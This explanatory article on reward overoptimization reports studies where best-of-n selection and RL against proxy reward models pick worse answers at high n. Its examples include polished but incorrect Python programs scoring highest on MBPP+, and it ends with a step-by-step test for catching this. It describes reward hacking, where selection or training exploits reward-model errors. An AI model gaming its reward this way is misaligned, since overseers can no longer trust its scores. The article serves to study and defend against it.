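In 12 further simulations, the errors were normally distributed but their size depended on quality. When bad responses had the larger errors, the gold score fell in four of six cases. At a correlation of 0.5, it dropped by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak at n = 4. The best possible response is only 1.73 standard deviations above average, so selection must have ended up worse than a random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%, but the gold score still dropped by 0.60.

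### One failure in mathematics

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. This gave 16 combinations of reward model, benchmark and format.

Accuracy clearly declined in only one case. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 points less often than the average answer. When the question was included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

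The missing question doesn't fully explain the failure. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the top 1% were again better than average, by 4.9 points, and there was no clear decline. In the failed test, they had put the answer in the user's message, where the question normally goes, and this may have contributed to the failure. No developer would deploy a reward model that way, so the case shows that such failures can happen but not that they are common.

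With the question included, none of the eight combinations showed a clear decline, but the intervals include small declines. For one Skywork model on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 0.5 points after its peak, with an interval from a 1.8-point rise to a 2.8-point fall.

### Code generation and the comparison with rank accuracy

Gui and colleagues ran a broader test on the correctness data that Frick and colleagues published with PPE, which has 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. They examined 13 reward models on each of the five benchmarks in the data, for 65 combinations. Their tail statistic is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring ones, minus the share among all 32.

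The statistic was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a test of Python programming. With Starling-7B, accuracy was 16.5 points lower with best-of-32 than with a random choice. With Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and then fell by 5.9 points. The incorrect programs with top scores looked polished because they were longer than other incorrect ones and more likely to be valid Python.

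These failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often. A reward model that passes this test on one language model's programs may therefore fail it on another's.

Gui and colleagues then checked whether a team can use the tail statistic to decide when to limit n. They split the prompts in half. If the statistic was negative in one half, they chose the best cap on n there and measured its effect in the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and the cap clearly helped in nine.

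| Predictor of a helpful cap | Area under the ROC curve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail statistic | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the highest proxy scores | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a case where the cap helped than to one where it didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. The tail statistic and rank accuracy did about equally well, and the difference could be due to chance. The six reward models with negative statistics had rank accuracies of only 39% to 54% on these programs, so an ordinary test on the right task would have identified them too.

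This weakens the case for replacing ordinary metrics. The simulations show that a reward model can rank most responses well and fail at the top, but the real data contain no clear example. With only 32 responses per prompt, the real data also can't reveal a fault in the top 1%. The tail statistic's practical advantage over rank accuracy is that it indicates which values of n are at risk.

An alternative to capping n is soft best-of-n, which chooses a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. In the six bad combinations, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, the same gain as capping n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, where a larger n also favored candidates with overestimated scores. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting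 was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

### High-scoring responses in reinforcement learning

A similar formula applies to training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/b), where r is the proxy score and b is the strength of the penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that proxy scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected gold score is then also an average of Q(u), but with weights proportional to e^(u/b) instead of u^(n−1). If b is 0.1, 63% of the weight falls on the top tenth of proxy scores.

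They conclude that errors among high-scoring responses are the main cause of overoptimization. The harm also depends on the kind of error. In one of their examples, the proxy reverses the order of the best responses but ranks all others correctly. If the reversal affects the best tenth, the policy's win rate against the original policy can't fall by more than 10 percentage points, because all the reversed responses are excellent. Bad responses that get top proxy scores, as in the MBPP+ results, do far more damage.

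In the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and then refined it by comparing pairs of responses. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last set of rubrics, the responses came from a wider range of strong models. GPT-4.1 also supplied the gold preferences. The researchers measured the rubrics' accuracy separately on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, which they call the high-reward region, and on pairs from its weaker base model. They then trained the base model with each set of rubrics and compared the results with Qwen3-8B.

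| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy, high-reward region | Accuracy, low-reward region | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

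Training results mostly improved as accuracy in the high-reward region improved. The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the strongest evidence for this, since the great pair led to better training results despite slightly lower accuracy in the low-reward region. But the pattern reverses in the last two rows, and with 1,000 prompts a difference of one or two points can easily be chance. With longer training, the win rates for the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then dropped quickly, while those for the diverse great pairs declined much later.

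*Chasing the Tail* counts ties as errors, so accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. A rubric with a limited number of criteria can give two good responses the same score. If a fifth of the pairs were tied and the rubric got 61% of the others right, the reported accuracy would be 49%. The responses from Qwen3-8B may also have been closer in quality, which lowers accuracy even if the rubric is equally sensitive throughout the range. The difference of about 20 points between the two regions therefore doesn't measure lost slope.

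### Running the test

The team starts by sampling responses to each prompt from the policy it plans to use, taking at least as many as the largest n it plans to use. It scores all the responses and ranks them within each prompt. If a program can check correctness, the team labels every response. Otherwise, it labels mostly top-ranked responses, plus a few chosen at random from the rest.

For K responses to a prompt, ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the average result of best-of-n over all possible subsets is

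V(n) = Σ g_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

Here g_j is the gold score of the response at rank j, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 64 responses per prompt, the top eight carry 42% of the weight at n = 4, 91% at n = 16 and 99.8% at n = 32. A team interested in best-of-16 could label those eight and two chosen at random from the other 56, so that each of the two stands for 28 responses. For 500 prompts, this takes 5,000 labels instead of 32,000.

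The next step is to plot the average gold score against the proxy quantile. If the curve rises all the way to the top, more samples help within the tested range. If it flattens at the end, extra samples are wasted, and if it turns down, n needs a cap. The quantile where the curve turns gives the approximate n at which the turn starts to matter, about n = 3 for the 75th percentile and about n = 65 for the 98.5th.

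The plot needs confidence intervals, which the team can calculate by resampling whole prompts. With 500 prompts, the share of correct answers at a single rank has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the last few points of the curve will jump around. Picking the highest point of V(n) after seeing the data also exaggerates the fall that follows it. The team should use half of the prompts to choose the cap and the other half to test it, as Gui and colleagues did. It should also plot separate curves for different types of task, since results on coding problems can be poor while the average looks fine.

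Best-of-n is a quick first check for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changed in a similar way under both methods as the proxy score rose, although it reached a higher peak under reinforcement learning. As with any validation for training, the team should also test samples from later in the run.

The results apply only up to the number of responses sampled per prompt. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that gives it a top score whatever its quality. A team with 32,000 responses would see about three. Such a response would be selected 0.16% of the time at n = 16 but 63% of the time at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a limited number of responses can rule out a decline of this kind at larger n.

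Extrapolation sometimes works. Gao and colleagues developed their formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. But they used a single setup in which the gold standard was itself a reward model, and a smooth formula can't predict a rare fault that is missing from the sample. A team that wants to raise n from 16 to 256 should first sample 256 responses for each of at least some of its prompts and label the highest-scoring response to each.
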